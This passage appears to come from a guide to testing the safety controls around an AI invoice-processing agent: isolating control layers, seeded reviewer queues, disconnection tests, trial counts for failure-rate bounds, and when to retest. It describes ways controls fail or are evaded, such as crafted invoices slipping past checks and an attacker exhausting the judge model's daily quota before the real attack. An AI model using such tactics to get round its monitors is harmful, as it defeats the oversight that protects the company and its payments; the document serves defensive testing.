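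To test a control by itself, testers usually bypass the agent's model and send tool calls directly to the control. Fokou did this because three models had refused every harmful request in preliminary tests, whether the controls were on or off. Even a system with no working controls would have scored perfectly on those tests.

Testers should record which cases each control missed as well as how many. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The new rules made no difference to any combination with three judge models, because other layers already caught all the extra cases.

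Reviewers' time limits the size of the first test. If testers send 200 crafted invoices through the system, about 160 will pass the check and take up nearly a third of the reviewers' monthly capacity. The company can spread the invoices over several months. Testing the payment service needs no human time, so testers can send it thousands of forbidden requests directly, along with requests for amounts just above and just below the ceiling.

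An attack that rarely works becomes more likely to succeed at least once as attempts accumulate, so software should repeat much of the informed attackers' work. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a tool that automatically runs adversarial conversations based on scenarios prepared by experts, and can rerun them on each version of an agent. Bousetouane's company makes the tool. A fixed library of attacks can only supplement the work of people who can invent new ones.

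The seeded queue tests whether reviewers trust the check too much. If they do miss 40% of unmarked planted invoices and 90% of those marked as passed, 20 of each would normally be enough to reveal the difference. Planting that many would take two months at the planned rate of 20 a month. If the difference appears, the company can hide the check's result until the reviewer has made a decision.

Disconnection tests should include controls that respond slowly, return nonsense or reach a usage limit. By default, Parallax allows its judge model 100 evaluations a day and then relies on rules and classifiers, so an attacker might use up those evaluations before sending the real attack. Parallax's approval service has a safer default, refusing any request that nobody answers within five minutes.

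Recovery is also limited, because Parallax keeps only 100 snapshots by default, for up to 30 days. Testers should make more than 100 destructive changes and then try to recover the first file they changed.

### How many trials a claim needs

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

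upper limit on the failure rate = 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Claimed limit | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 1.6% | 188 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

Fokou's system could therefore have a false alarm rate of about 6%, even though it raised no false alarms on 50 legitimate actions. At the invoice company, that rate would mean nearly 600 false alarms a month. In one of Yang's test sets, the rules and a judge never missed the same harmful action in 129 cases, but the true rate at which both miss could still be about 2.3%.

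The 1.6% in the table is the invoice company's own target, equivalent to 0.16 of every ten crafted invoices getting through. A system with exactly that failure rate has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 188 trials. To pass reliably, the system needs a failure rate well below 1.6%, or the company has to run more trials and allow some failures. With one failure in *n* trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the 1.6% claim would take about 300 trials.

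Small tests of separate layers can't replace a test of the whole system. If each of three controls passes thirty trials without a failure, the results support an upper limit of 10% on each control's failure rate. Multiplying those limits gives 0.1%, but only if the controls fail independently, which is what the company is trying to find out. Thirty trials of the whole system without a failure support an upper limit of 10% on its failure rate.

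The trials also have to resemble the cases the company cares about. Sending 188 rewordings of one invoice mostly tests a single attack. Even 188 different attacks are weak evidence of how the layers would handle someone who studies the defences and writes a new attack, so the 3/*n* rule suits ordinary errors better than crafted inputs.

This method cannot establish very low failure rates. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish the rates that life-critical software requires, and that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at those rates. For the payment service, engineers can instead check every rule in its short code and test each one at its limits.

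### When to repeat the tests

The company should repeat the relevant tests after any change to the model, its instructions, the harness, the agent's permissions or the reviewers' screen, and after any increase in the reviewers' workload.

A model can change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign was the model name recorded with each reply. The invoice company should log that name for every call and rerun its tests when it changes. Results can also vary when the model stays the same. In two of Yang's collections, run under different conditions, the same recorded version of Claude Sonnet raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one and 76 of 379 in the other.

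Răduță and colleagues recommend testing a change on a fixed set of known cases, then trying it on a small share of live work, such as 10%, with automatic rollback if results get worse. At the invoice company, a month-long trial at 10% would cover about 1,000 invoices, including about 20 with ordinary errors and one crafted by an attacker. The trial could reveal a large rise in errors but would provide almost no evidence about attacks, so the informed attackers need to test the new version before it goes live.

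Even if nothing seems to have changed, a program can send the payment service a forbidden request every hour, and staff can run the disconnection tests monthly and the full plan every quarter. When a test finds a fault, the team should add that case to the fixed set to check that the fault does not return. The team then needs new cases to measure the miss rate, because the repaired system will pass the old ones.
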